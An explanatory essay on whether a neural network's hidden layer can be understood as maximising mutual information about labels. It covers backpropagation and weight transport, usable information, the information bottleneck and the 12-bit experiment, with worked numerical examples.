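# Can a hidden layer be understood as maximising information about the labels without following a gradient?

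## Background: how hidden layers are trained and how information is measured

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Data pass through it in layers of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a fixed function to the total. In supervised learning, each training example pairs an input X, such as the pixels of a photograph, with a label Y, the correct answer for that input, such as "cat". Training changes the weights until the answers at the output layer match the labels. The layers between input and output are the hidden layers.

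Most neural networks learn by following the gradient of their error, which gives the direction to move each weight to reduce that error. Some learning rules train networks without computing this gradient. One proposed explanation for why they work is that they increase the information hidden layers carry about the labels, with "information" defined as in communication theory.

### A layer with no correct answer of its own

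Training an output unit is fairly simple, because the label gives the value the unit should have had and the weights can be changed to shrink the difference. Hidden units have no such target. The label "cat" on a photograph doesn't specify what the fortieth hidden unit should have done. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, described hidden units as those whose "actual or desired states are not specified by the task". The learning procedure therefore has to determine what these units should represent. Perceptrons, an earlier kind of network, also had intermediate "feature analysers", but their designers fixed the incoming connections by hand, so those units learned nothing.

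One of the 1986 test problems illustrates the difficulty. The input is a row of six units, each on or off, and the network must decide whether the pattern is symmetrical about its middle. No single input unit helps, because the pattern is just as likely to be symmetrical whether that unit is on or off. Adding up evidence from individual inputs therefore doesn't work, and the network needs hidden units that respond to combinations. Rumelhart and colleagues gave it two. After 1,425 passes through the 64 possible patterns, each hidden unit had weights of equal size and opposite sign on mirror-image positions, an arrangement nobody had specified. The three sizes on each side of the middle were about 3.6, 7.2 and 14.2, a ratio of 1:2:4, though they did not run in that order across the row. When the pattern is symmetrical, the weighted inputs cancel and both hidden units stay off. When it is not,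 one of them comes on.

In *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning*, Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2016) compared ways of training a small linear network. When they trained only the output layer and left the hidden layer fixed, the error hardly fell. Sending the same reward signal to every neuron worked, but slowly. This method gets worse as the number of neurons grows, because estimates of each neuron's contribution to the shared reward become noisier. Backpropagation, which sends each hidden neuron its own error signal, rapidly reduced the error towards zero. So the hidden weights have to change, and the quality of the teaching signal (whatever a hidden layer receives during training that depends on the labels) matters a great deal.

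### Backpropagation on one hidden layer

Take a network with a single hidden layer, and write T for the activity of that layer. Two formulas describe the whole network:

T = φ(W₀X)

Ŷ = WT

W₀ is the table of weights from the input to the hidden layer, and W is the table from the hidden layer to the output. Each hidden unit applies the activation function φ to its weighted sum. This function is usually nonlinear, for instance an S-shaped curve that flattens at both ends. Ŷ is the network's output. The encoder is the part of the network that turns X into T, and the readout is the part that predicts Y from T.

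A loss is a single number that measures how wrong the answers are. With the error e = Y − Ŷ, a common choice is half the sum of the squared entries of e over all training examples. The loss gradient lists the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight, which is how fast the loss would rise if only that weight grew slightly. Gradient descent repeatedly takes a small step along the negative gradient, the direction of steepest descent.

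Backpropagation is the algorithm that computes the gradient, in two passes. The forward pass runs the network and stores T and Ŷ. The backward pass starts from the error at the output and applies the chain rule of calculus to work out how each earlier quantity contributed. For one example, the resulting changes are:

ΔW = η e Tᵀ

ΔW₀ = η [(Wᵀe) ⊙ φ′(W₀X)] Xᵀ

Here η is a small step size, φ′ is the slope of the activation function and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Wᵀ, the transpose of W, holds the same numbers as W, arranged to carry signals from the output units back to the hidden ones. The product Wᵀe stands in for the missing correct answer. It gives each hidden unit the sum of the output errors, each weighted by the strength of that unit's connection to the output. With more hidden layers, the same step repeats for each layer, moving back from the output.

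A simple example network has one input, two hidden units and one output, and leaves out φ. The input is 1, both incoming weights are 0.5, and the outgoing weights are 2 and −1. Both hidden units then have activity 0.5, and the output is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. If the label is 1, the error is 0.5. Multiplying it by the outgoing weights gives the hidden units the signals 1 and −0.5. With a step size of 0.1, the incoming weights move to 0.6 and 0.45. Even with the outgoing weights unchanged, the output is now 1.2 − 0.45 = 0.75, and the error has halved.

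### The weight transport problem

The two hidden units in that example had the same input, activity and output error, but one unit's incoming weight had to increase and the other's had to decrease. The units differed only in their outgoing weights, so any rule that computes the exact gradient must make those weights available where the incoming weights change.

This is trivial on a computer, where the program reads W from memory, but it is a serious problem in a brain. A synapse onto a neuron would have to adjust itself according to the strengths of other synapses, at the far end of that neuron's output fibre. Stephen Grossberg named this the weight transport problem in 1987, and *Dendritic structure enables powerful plasticity* (von Hünerbein, Benitez and colleagues, 2026) reports that there is still no known biological mechanism for copying weights directly from one synapse to another.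 Signals can travel backwards along nerve fibres, but Lillicrap and colleagues point out that they are orders of magnitude too slow. A separate set of feedback connections could carry the error, but each would have to match the strength of the corresponding forward connection, and neuroscientists do not believe that the brain's two-way wiring is that exact.

*The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) lists three objections to backpropagation as a model of the brain: it requires weight transport, each weight change depends on an error that is not available at the synapse, and real neurons emit spikes, which have no well-defined derivative. Rumelhart and colleagues conceded in 1986 that their procedure was not a plausible account of learning in brains.

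Von Hünerbein and colleagues review several proposed ways around the problem. Some rules require feedback weights to match the forward weights only in sign. Others start the two sets of weights at arbitrary values, apply the same updates to both and let the initial values decay, but this requires transporting weight updates instead of weights. More recent proposals use the noise in neural activity to estimate the distant weights. Feedback alignment, which later sections examine most closely, is a cruder rule that replaces Wᵀ with a fixed random matrix.

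Alternatives to backpropagation have not replaced it in practice. *The brain as a blueprint* (2025), a survey of brain-inspired methods, notes that standard deep learning still sends error gradients back through the entire network. The alternatives are interesting for what they imply about brains and what they reveal about which parts of the gradient computation are needed for learning.

### Entropy and mutual information

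The vocabulary of information comes from telephone and telegraph engineering. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, measured information by the logarithm of the number of possible messages. He called the unit for base-2 logarithms a "bit", a word he took from the statistician J. W. Tukey. A switch with two positions stores one bit. The measure ignores meaning, since Shannon held that the "semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem". Likewise, the claim that a hidden layer carries information about the label "cat" is about probabilities, not the meaning of "cat".

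Entropy measures uncertainty. For a label Y that takes the value y with probability p(y),

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

If half the photographs are cats and half are dogs, H(Y) is 1 bit. Ten equally common digits give about 3.32 bits. If 99 photographs in 100 are cats, the entropy drops to about 0.08 bits, because the label is almost certain in advance.

Conditional entropy, H(Y|T), is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, once T is known. To compute it, take the entropy of Y separately for each value of T and average the results, weighting each by how often that value occurs. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

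I(T;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|T)

The mutual information I(T;Y) is the average reduction, in bits, of uncertainty about the label Y from knowing the hidden activity T. It is zero when T and Y are independent, and it cannot exceed H(Y). Sudan and Kim (2006, *Lecture 3*) write it as a single sum over the joint probabilities, Σ p(t,y) log₂ [p(t,y) / (p(t)p(y))], which shows that swapping T and Y leaves it unchanged.

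Suppose the hidden layer is a single unit that is either on (1) or off (0), with these joint probabilities:

| | Y = cat | Y = dog | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| T = 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Before we observe T, cats and dogs are equally likely, so H(Y) = 1 bit. When the unit is on, the probability of a cat is 0.8, and the entropy is −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2, or about 0.722 bits. When the unit is off, the probability of a dog is 0.8, which gives the same entropy. So H(Y|T) ≈ 0.722 bits, and I(T;Y) ≈ 0.278 bits. Guessing the likelier animal from the unit's state is right 80% of the time, although knowing that state provides only a little more than a quarter of the missing information about the label.

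One unit can carry more information than another but give less accurate guesses. For example, a second unit might come on for half of the cats and never for a dog. When it is on, which happens a quarter of the time, no uncertainty is left. When it is off, the odds are two to one for a dog, with an entropy of about 0.918 bits. The average entropy is 0.689 bits, so this unit carries about 0.311 bits of information, more than the first, but the best guess from it is right only 75% of the time. Raising information about the labels is therefore related to reducing errors, but not equivalent to it.

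### What a hidden layer cannot exceed

A hidden layer has no access to the label when it processes a new input. This puts a ceiling on what it can carry, known as the data processing inequality:

I(T;Y) ≤ I(X;Y)

It holds because T is computed from X alone, so T cannot contain any information about Y that X does not. The same reasoning applies to each layer of a deeper network, so information about the label can only stay the same or fall from one layer to the next.

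The inequality assumes that T depends on the label only through X. Labels influence the weights during training, but once the weights are fixed, T for a new example depends only on that example's input and any random noise the layer adds, which does not affect the argument. Training therefore cannot add label information that the input lacks. If I(T;Y) rises, the layer is preserving more of the label information in X.

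The symmetry detector's hidden layer reaches the ceiling. Eight of the 64 patterns are symmetrical, so if all patterns are equally common, H(Y) is about 0.544 bits. The full input determines the label, so I(X;Y) is also about 0.544 bits. Each input unit alone carries no information about the label. The two trained hidden units are both off for symmetrical patterns and for no others, so together they carry all 0.544 bits, the most any hidden layer could.

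### Three questions to keep apart

"The hidden layer maximises information about the labels" can answer at least three different questions, which writers on the subject often treat as one.

One question is what trained layers end up containing. This is a matter of measurement, and it can be asked of networks trained by any method. The information bottleneck account holds that good layers keep what is relevant to the label and discard the rest of the input. Most tests of it have addressed this question, using networks trained with ordinary backpropagation.

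Another question is what a learning rule increases while it runs. *Learning with augmented target information* (2023) proposes that feedback alignment works by adding to the target information in the hidden layer, as an alternative to the usual view that it works by approximating the gradient. A measurement at the end of training cannot settle this claim. Testing it would require measuring the information during training and showing that the increase accounts for the learning rather than merely accompanying it.

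The remaining question is what a learning rule was designed to increase, which can be found in its derivation. Backpropagation on a squared error was designed to reduce that error, even if training also increases other quantities. In other rules, the weight changes are derived from an information measure.

These questions have different answers for the symmetry detector. Its rule was designed to reduce squared error, and its trained hidden layer contains all the label information there is, but training did not increase that information. The hidden units take continuous values and the starting weights were random, so even before training each of the 64 patterns almost certainly produced a distinct pair of activities. Anyone with a complete list of those pairs could have looked up the correct label for each pattern. By the strict definition, I(T;Y) was therefore at its maximum of 0.544 bits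 before the first weight changed, even though the network could not yet do the task.

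## Information that is present and information that can be used

In the symmetry detector, I(T;Y) was already at its maximum before training began. The same is true of many larger networks. The claim that a hidden layer learns to maximise I(T;Y) is empty for all of these networks, because training cannot increase it any further.

### Why I(T;Y) often cannot rise

Suppose the encoder is deterministic and gives distinct inputs distinct activities. The data processing inequality caps I(T;Y) at I(X;Y). But if no two inputs share an activity, a long enough lookup table recovers X from T, so the inequality also holds in the other direction, I(X;Y) ≤ I(T;Y), and therefore

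I(T;Y) = I(X;Y)

Training does not enter into this argument. The equality holds for random weights, for well-trained weights and for weights trained on the wrong labels.

The first condition, determinism, is usually met, because every layer of a standard network computes a fixed function of its input, apart from rounding. Armano (2025) says in *Information flow in multilayer perceptrons* that most studies of information in networks ignore this fact.

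Many image networks merge different inputs as they process them, but a network can classify images as well as a standard one without merging any before its final step. Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018) showed this in *i-RevNet* by building a network from reversible blocks. Each block splits its activity into two halves, a and b, and outputs b and a + F(b), where F is an ordinary stack of layers. To recover a from the output, one can read off b, recompute F(b) and subtract it from a + F(b). On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the network's error rate was 24.7%, the same as that of a standard network called ResNet. It needed 181 million weights to match ResNet, which has 26 million, and a version with 29 million had an error rate of 26.7%.

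In exact arithmetic, then, I(T;Y) stayed constant in all those layers while the network went from guessing among 1,000 classes to getting three quarters of the photographs right, so something else in the hidden layers must have improved. Jacobsen and colleagues found that deeper layers drew examples of the same class together and made the classes easier to separate with a linear boundary.

A network need not be specially built to have this property. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves it for transformers, the architecture behind most language models. For any two different prompts, the squared distance between their final activities is a function of the weights. If the network's components are smooth enough, this function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weight settings with no volume. One example of weights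 that separate the prompts rules out the first possibility, so randomly drawn weights give the two prompts the same activity with probability zero. A step of gradient descent cannot map a region with volume to a set without any, so the probability is still zero after any finite number of steps. In billions of comparisons on six language models, Nikolaou and colleagues found no two prompts with the same activity.

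Their theorem covers gradient descent, but the proof doesn't depend on the step reducing the loss. It requires only a smooth update that does not flatten the space of weights, so the theorem should also hold for feedback alignment in networks with smooth units.

*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) notes that transformers are invertible only on a restricted set of inputs, such as actual text, because their components send many conceivable inputs to the same output. The argument here still holds, since mutual information is an average over the inputs that occur.

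### One bit that a linear readout cannot reach

The exclusive-or (XOR) problem illustrates the difference between having information and being able to use it. The input is a pair (x₁, x₂), where each entry is +1 or −1 and all four pairs are equally likely. The label is the product, Y = x₁x₂, so it is +1 when the entries agree and −1 when they differ. Both labels are equally likely, so H(Y) = 1 bit.

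Let the hidden layer simply copy the input, T = (x₁, x₂). The label follows from T with certainty, so I(T;Y) = 1 bit.

A linear readout computes z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b and outputs 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) as the probability that the label is +1. Its penalty on each example is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label, which equals log₂(1 + e^(−Yz)) bits. The average penalty is the readout's cross-entropy.

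No choice of weights brings this average below 1 bit. The penalty curve bends upwards, so the average penalty is at least as large as the penalty at the average value of Yz. Since Y = x₁x₂ and each entry squared is 1,

Yz = w₁x₂ + w₂x₁ + b x₁x₂

Each of the three terms averages to zero over the four inputs. The penalty at zero is log₂ 2 = 1 bit, the same as for a readout that ignores T and always gives each label probability 1/2. So the best linear readout extracts 0 bits of information about the label from a layer that contains 1 bit.

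Adding a third unit equal to x₁x₂ to the layer lets the readout set z to c times this unit, which makes Yz equal to c on every example. With c = 3 the cross-entropy is about 0.07 bits, and it approaches zero as c grows, so the readout can extract nearly the whole bit. I(T;Y) has not changed, because the new unit is a function of the other two.

The amount of usable information depends on the kind of readout, so the figure of 0 bits can change with a different one. A readout that draws one straight line through the plane of inputs and assigns a separate label probability to each side could extract about 0.311 bits. It would put (+1, +1) on one side, where the label is certain, and the other three pairs on the other side, where the odds are two to one.

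### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned this into a definition. It starts from a family V of permitted readouts. Each readout f in the family takes T, or no input at all, and returns a probability for every possible label. Then:

- H_V(Y|T) is the lowest average of −log₂ f[T](Y) that any readout in V can achieve.
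- H_V(Y) is the lowest average when the readouts receive no input.
- I_V(T→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|T) is the usable information.

If a readout in the family V outputs a given set of probabilities for some value of T, V must also contain a readout that outputs those probabilities for every value of T. This condition makes it possible to ignore T, which ensures that usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals I(T;Y). For the XOR layer that copies its input, I(T;Y) is 1 bit, but I_V(T→Y) is 0 bits when V is the family of linear readouts described above.

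Squared error also fits the scheme. Xu and colleagues showed that when every readout in V predicts a bell curve of fixed width centred on a linear function of T, usable information becomes the amount of variance in Y that linear regression explains.

Usable information can rise from one layer to the next because the data processing inequality can fail when V is restricted. Applying the encoder and then any readout of T gives a readout of X that is just as good. If V contains every function, it contains this combination, so T can never offer more usable information than X. But if V contains only linear readouts and the encoder is nonlinear, the combination isn't linear and V excludes it. T can then offer more than X, because the hidden layer has done a computation that a linear readout cannot do.

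Encryption is an extreme case. Someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt an intercepted message, so the encrypted text has the same mutual information with any label as the plain text. But an ordinary text classifier could extract almost nothing from it. Decrypting the message raises the usable information and encrypting it lowers it, while the mutual information stays the same. A hidden layer can therefore lower usable information as well as raise it.

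The amount of usable information a layer adds also depends on the choice of V. If V includes networks with a hidden layer of their own, some readout in V can solve XOR from the raw pair (x₁, x₂), so the product unit adds no usable information. A reported increase in a layer's usable information therefore means little unless the report also specifies V.

Usable information is also easier to estimate from samples. Estimating mutual information generally takes a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of units. For usable information, Xu and colleagues proved that the estimation error shrinks at a known rate as the number of examples grows, provided that the family V is not too complex. They also compared the two measures on artificial videos of moving digits. Because the digits moved by fixed rules, every pair of frames had the same mutual information, so mutual information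 could not be used to put the frames in order. Usable information, with a neural network as V, recovered the order of frames fewer than nine steps apart.

Kleinman, Achille and colleagues (2020), in *Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training*, tracked a version of the measure as networks learned. They trained a small separate network to predict the label from a layer's activity, and subtracted its cross-entropy on unseen examples from H(Y). In one task, the input described a coloured checkerboard and the colours of several targets, and the network had to choose the target that matched the checkerboard's dominant colour. With ten colours and ten possible answers, usable information about the answer increased from layer to layer, whereas mutual information cannot increase in this way. They also trained an image network, ResNet-18, to sort ten kinds of object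 into two arbitrary groups. Usable information about the group in its last layer rose towards the maximum of 1 bit as accuracy improved.

By 2026 researchers were also using this way of measuring to compare networks. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) starts from the same distinction: a layer that encodes Y in a highly nonlinear way can have high mutual information with Y but little information that a linear readout can use.

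### A lower bound that ordinary training already raises

A readout's cross-entropy also puts a floor under I(T;Y) itself. Write p(y|t) for the true probability of label y given activity t, and q(y|t) for the probability that the readout reports. The cross-entropy, CE, is the average of −log₂ q(Y|T). Adding and subtracting log₂ p(Y|T) splits it into two parts:

CE = H(Y|T) + average of log₂ [p(Y|T) / q(Y|T)]

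The second part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the reported probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two agree. So H(Y|T) ≤ CE, and subtracting both sides from H(Y) gives

I(T;Y) ≥ H(Y) − CE

*The IM Algorithm* (Barber and Agakov, 2003) proposes maximising a bound of this kind because mutual information is usually too hard to compute.

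The single unit that identifies the likelier animal 80% of the time carries 0.278 bits whatever the readout, but the bound on that information depends on the confidence the readout reports. At 80% confidence, the bound is exact. At 90%, the cross-entropy is about 0.786 bits and the bound is 0.214. At 99%, the cross-entropy is about 1.34 bits and the bound is −0.34, which is true but useless.

Cross-entropy is also the standard loss for training classifiers. Because the data fix H(Y), lowering the loss raises H(Y) − CE by the same amount. Any learning rule that reduces this loss therefore raises a lower bound on the label information in the layer feeding the readout, whether or not the rule follows a gradient.

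Training does not necessarily raise I(T;Y). *A unifying mutual information view of metric learning* (2020) divides the minimisation of the loss into two alternating steps. Changing the readout's weights reduces the mismatch between reported and true probabilities without affecting H(Y|T), while changing the encoder's weights can lower H(Y|T) itself. But if the encoder is deterministic and keeps inputs distinct, H(Y|T) is already as low as it can go. Every reduction in the loss then comes from reducing the mismatch, even when the encoder changes, so the lower bound on I(T;Y) rises while I(T;Y) stays the same.

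XOR shows the same thing. The true value is 1 bit throughout, but the best linear readout gives a bound of 0 bits before the product unit appears and 1 bit afterwards.

If feedback alignment reduces a classifier's loss, the bound rises, whatever caused the reduction. A rising bound is therefore not evidence for an information-based explanation of feedback alignment over a gradient-based one.

The bound also applies only to averages over the true distribution of examples. A network that memorises its training set can bring the cross-entropy on that set close to zero while its predictions on new examples get worse. Kleinman and colleagues therefore computed the cross-entropy on examples that the readout had not seen.

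### More mutual information need not give better features

In *Learning deep representations by mutual information estimation and maximization*, Hjelm, Fedorov and colleagues (2018) trained an encoder without labels by directly maximising an estimate of the mutual information between an image and the network's output. Their method, Deep InfoMax, outperformed several other unsupervised methods. They also reported that building knowledge about local parts of the image into the objective made the features considerably more useful.

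Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019), in *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*, asked whether information was the reason such methods worked. They cut images of handwritten digits in half, encoded the top and bottom halves separately, and maximised an estimate of the information between the two codes, without using the labels. They then trained a linear classifier to identify the digit from the code for the top half. As a baseline, a linear classifier given the raw pixels of the top half was right about 85% of the time.

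The first experiment used encoders that are invertible whatever their weights, so the true information between the codes could not change. Yet both the estimated information and the classifier's accuracy rose during training. The estimators are lower bounds, and they favoured codes that a simple readout could use.

They then trained an encoder of the same invertible design to make the linear classifier's job as hard as possible. Accuracy fell below the raw-pixel baseline, although the information between the two halves was still at its maximum. An invertible encoder also preserves everything that the half-image reveals about the digit, so the information about the label, I(T;Y), stayed constant while the classifier's accuracy fell. Similarly, a losslessly compressed image file keeps all the information in the pixels, but few people would expect a linear classifier to do well on its raw bits.

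Tighter estimates did not give better features either. Each estimator uses a critic, which scores whether two codes come from the same image, and a more powerful critic can bring the estimate closer to the true value. But encoders trained with the most powerful critic barely beat the raw pixels, while the simplest critic gave the loosest estimate and the best features. In another test, Tschannen and colleagues trained two kinds of encoder to reach the same estimated information. Convolutional encoders, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, gave clearly better features than fully connected ones, even though both reached about 94% accuracy when trained with labels.

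They concluded that maximising mutual information is not sufficient for good features, and that the success of these methods is only loosely connected to it. Their alternative explanation is that the methods work because they pull codes from the same image together and push codes from different images apart. The experiments used small images and judged features mainly by linear readouts, and a stronger readout might rank the encoders differently. But the invertible encoders are counterexamples, at any scale, to the idea that information alone determines feature quality.

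A more recent result suggests the same for information about the input. In *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) modelled the inputs to four layers of ResNet-18 with bell-curve distributions and added noise, which let them compute mutual information exactly. In three of the layers, the trained filters carried less information about the input than random filters did, for instance 206 bits against 261 in one layer at the lowest noise level. Yet in two of those three, a linear decoder reconstructed the input better from the trained filters when the noise was low. This can happen because mutual information counts every direction the filters can distinguish, including those in which the input hardly varies, while reconstruction error depends mostly on the directions in which the input varies a lot.

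### When I(T;Y) does change

The argument that I(T;Y) is constant needs a deterministic encoder and distinct activities. If either condition fails, learning can raise the literal quantity.

In the earlier XOR example with a single hidden unit, T = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. If w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, the unit copies x₁, which by itself carries no information about the label, so I(T;Y) is zero. If w₂ is 0.001 instead, the four inputs produce the activities 1.001, 0.999, −0.999 and −1.001. These are all different, so I(T;Y) is a full bit, its maximum. Any nonzero w₂, however small, has the same effect.

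Now suppose the layer is quantised, so that the unit's activity is rounded to the nearest tenth. With w₂ = 0.001, the unit outputs only 1.0 or −1.0, and the bit is lost. If learning raises w₂ to 0.3, the activities become 1.3, 0.7, −0.7 and −1.3, and the bit is recovered. For this layer, the statement that learning raised I(T;Y) is both true and informative. Nikolaou and colleagues also identify quantisation as one way for transformers to give different prompts the same activity.

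A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, outputs its weighted sum when that is positive and zero otherwise, so it gives the same output for every input with a negative sum. In the XOR problem, a ReLU that receives x₁ + x₂ outputs 2 for (+1, +1) and 0 for the other three pairs, and carries 0.311 bits about the label. Adding a second ReLU that receives −x₁ − x₂, and so responds only to (−1, −1), raises the layer's information about the label to the full bit. Both units output 0 for (+1, −1) and (−1, +1), so the layer keeps only 1.5 of the 2 bits in the input. It still loses no information about the label, and a linear readout can now extract the whole bit.

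Losses of this kind may be large in real image networks. Spiridonov and colleagues studied nine networks trained on ImageNet. In seven of them, a linear decoder could recover nearly all the variance in the first layer's input but only 10% to 40% of the variance in the last layer's input. A stronger decoder could recover more. The figures also concern information about each layer's input, so they do not show how much label information the layers lose, if any.

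A layer with fewer units than its input has dimensions can still preserve all the information in that input. The single XOR unit, for example, kept four two-dimensional inputs apart. But when inputs vary continuously in every direction, a continuous encoder that maps them to fewer dimensions must give some of them the same activity. The label information that remains can then depend on which inputs are merged, and learning can change which ones are.

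Suppose a unit in a noisy layer has a weighted sum of +a for one label and −a for the other, and the two labels are equally common. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 is added to the sum, and the unit switches on when the total is positive. With a = 1, the noise flips the unit 16% of the time, and I(T;Y) is about 0.37 bits. With a = 2, the noise flips it about 2% of the time, and I(T;Y) is about 0.84 bits.

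This increase is real, but doubling the weights achieves it without changing what the unit detects. Barber and Agakov had the same problem with noisy linear encoders. Maximising their bound pushed unconstrained weights towards infinity, so they had to restrict the size of the weights. Anyone claiming that a rule raises information in a noisy layer therefore has to state the noise level and what keeps the weights from growing.

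It also matters where the noise comes from. If it is part of the network as it runs, I(T;Y) is a property of the network. But researchers sometimes add noise to a deterministic network to have something to measure, as Spiridonov and colleagues did. Many studies of the information bottleneck instead sort activities into bins, because I(X;T) can otherwise be infinite. In both cases, the result depends partly on the noise level or bin width the researchers chose.

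## The information bottleneck account of what deep networks learn

The information bottleneck (IB) considers both the label information I(T;Y) and I(X;T), the information a layer keeps about its input. A layer that copies a photograph pixel by pixel keeps all the available label information, but it also keeps details such as the lighting and background. The IB objective penalises keeping such details.

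### The objective

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, started from a problem in data compression, not from neural networks. A recording of speech takes far more bits than a transcript, so someone who wants only the words can compress it heavily. But the standard theory of lossy compression needs a formula for how bad each kind of error is, and nobody knows the right one for speech. Tishby and colleagues replaced the formula with a second variable Y, such as the transcript. They looked for the encoder, possibly a random one, that minimises

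I(X;T) − β I(T;Y)

The number β sets how many bits about X the encoder may keep in T for each bit gained about Y. At β = 0 the best T is a constant, which holds no information about X. As β increases, T keeps finer detail about X.

Suppose there are four equally common kinds of photograph, A, B, C and D. Kinds A and B show a cat with probability 0.9, and C and D with probability 0.1. With β = 2, four possible encoders compare as follows:

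| Encoder | I(X;T) | I(T;Y) | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copies the kind | 2 | 0.531 | 0.938 |
| Reports the pair (A/B or C/D) | 1 | 0.531 | −0.062 |
| Reports the pair, but wrongly 5.4% of the time | 0.697 | 0.407 | −0.118 |

Copying uses one bit to distinguish A from B and C from D, which doesn't help predict the label. Armstrong (2026), in *Source-Side Sufficiency for the Information Bottleneck*, proved a general version of this. Treating all inputs with the same label probabilities alike leaves I(T;Y) unchanged and lowers I(X;T) by exactly the amount of information the encoder had used to distinguish them. The encoder in the last row is optimal at β = 2. Below about β = 1.56 the constant encoder is optimal, and as β grows the best error rate shrinks towards zero.

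Statisticians call the encoder that outputs the pair a minimal sufficient statistic. A statistic is sufficient if it keeps all the label information, so that I(T;Y) = I(X;Y), and minimal if it can be computed from every other sufficient statistic. Grouping inputs by their label probabilities always produces a minimal sufficient statistic. But if every photograph has slightly different label probabilities, each group contains a single photograph and nothing is compressed. The IB objective generalises this by letting the encoder be random and lose some label information in exchange for compression.

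Tishby and colleagues also derived a condition that the best encoder satisfies:

p(t|x) ∝ p(t) · 2^(−βD)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, in bits, between the label probabilities given x and those given t. Each input therefore goes mostly to values of T whose label probabilities are close to its own. Their algorithm starts from an arbitrary assignment, computes how common each value of T is and the label probabilities given that value, reassigns the inputs by the formula, and repeats. It can stop at a solution that is only locally best. Bruno and Vaccaro (2026), in *The Information Bottleneck and the Privacy Funnel are NP-hard*, proved that no fast algorithm can compute the optimal value in every case unless P = NP.

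This procedure optimises an information measure without following a gradient, but it is not a learning rule for a network. It needs the full joint distribution of X and Y, and it updates a table of probabilities with a separate row for each input. A network has no such table and can change T only through its weights. Changing a weight to suit one input usually changes the activity for many others.

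### Layers in the information plane

*Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle* (Tishby and Zaslavsky, 2015) applied the objective to hidden layers. The data processing inequality implies that neither I(X;T) nor I(T;Y) can increase from one layer to the next. The information plane plots I(X;T) horizontally and I(T;Y) vertically, so each layer is a point and a network is a path from the upper right towards the lower left. A curve on the plane shows the most information about the labels that any encoder could keep for a given I(X;T). In 2015 the path was hypothetical, because Tishby and Zaslavsky had not measured a trained network.

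They also argued that layers have to compress. With n training examples, the label information measured on those examples can exceed the true value by an amount of order K|Y|/√n, where |Y| is the number of labels and K is the effective number of states of the layer, roughly 2^I(X;T). Each extra bit about the input doubles K, so keeping the same bound on this error requires four times as many examples. They concluded that "compression is thus necessary for generalization", meaning good performance on new examples.

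The bound does not support such a strong conclusion, because it only limits the worst-case gap, and the actual gap may be small even when the limit is large. Jacobsen and colleagues built a reversible network that merges no images before its final step, and it classified photographs as accurately as a standard network.

Tishby and Zaslavsky saw no reason to think that existing training algorithms would reach the optimal point, and called for new ones. Two years later, *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby, 2017) reported that ordinary training brought layers very close to the curve.

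### The 12-bit experiment

Their task was small enough to enumerate every input. Twelve points spread evenly over a sphere are each on or off, which gives 4,096 equally likely patterns, or 12 bits. The label depends only on properties that stay the same when the sphere rotates. Rotations sort the patterns into 64 groups, so an encoder that outputs only the group keeps all the label information in at most 6 bits. The labelling rule computes a number from the pattern and converts its difference from a threshold into the probability that the label is 1. The labels are therefore slightly random, and I(X;Y) is about 0.99 bits.

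The network had narrow, fully connected layers of 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 units. The units used tanh, an S-shaped function with values between −1 and 1, except in the final layer, which used a sigmoid. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained the network on the cross-entropy loss by stochastic gradient descent, using backpropagation to compute the gradients. Stochastic gradient descent estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step, so its updates are noisy. They trained 50 copies, each with different starting weights and a different random training sample, which in the main experiment contained 85% of the patterns.

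To measure information, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided the range from −1 to 1 into 30 equal bins and replaced each unit's activity with its bin. I(X;T) then falls when patterns that used to occupy different combinations of bins come to share one. Without bins, it would stay at 12 bits throughout training for any layer that gave every pattern a distinct activity. Since they knew the exact rule, they could compute both quantities over all 4,096 patterns, including those left out of training.

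At the start of training, the deeper layers had lost much of the label information. During the first few hundred epochs (passes through the training data), I(T;Y) rose in every layer. I(X;T) then fell slowly for most of the remaining epochs, up to about 10,000. It fell fastest in the layers nearest the output.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby also compared the average gradient in each layer with its variation between batches. Until about epoch 350, the average was much larger, so the weights drifted steadily in one direction. After that, the variation was much larger, and the weights moved almost at random. Compression began at about the same epoch as this change.

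They drew three claims from these results:

- Training has two phases, a short one that fits the labels and a long one that compresses the input.
- Compression is what makes deep networks generalise. They believed it to be "largely responsible for the absence of overfitting".
- The noise of stochastic gradient descent causes the compression.

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby's plots clearly show the two phases, which appeared again on a second artificial task with a different rule. For MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, they checked only that the gradients changed from drift to noise, and did not measure information. The main dispute became whether the networks really compress information or the compression is an artefact of the bins used to estimate it, which the next section covers.

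Even in Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby's own experiment, the evidence that compression improves generalisation was mixed. In networks trained on 85% of the patterns, label information mostly kept rising during the compression phase. In networks trained on only 5%, it fell significantly, and they attributed this overfitting largely to compression. If compression causes overfitting when data are scarce, it can't be a general protection against it.

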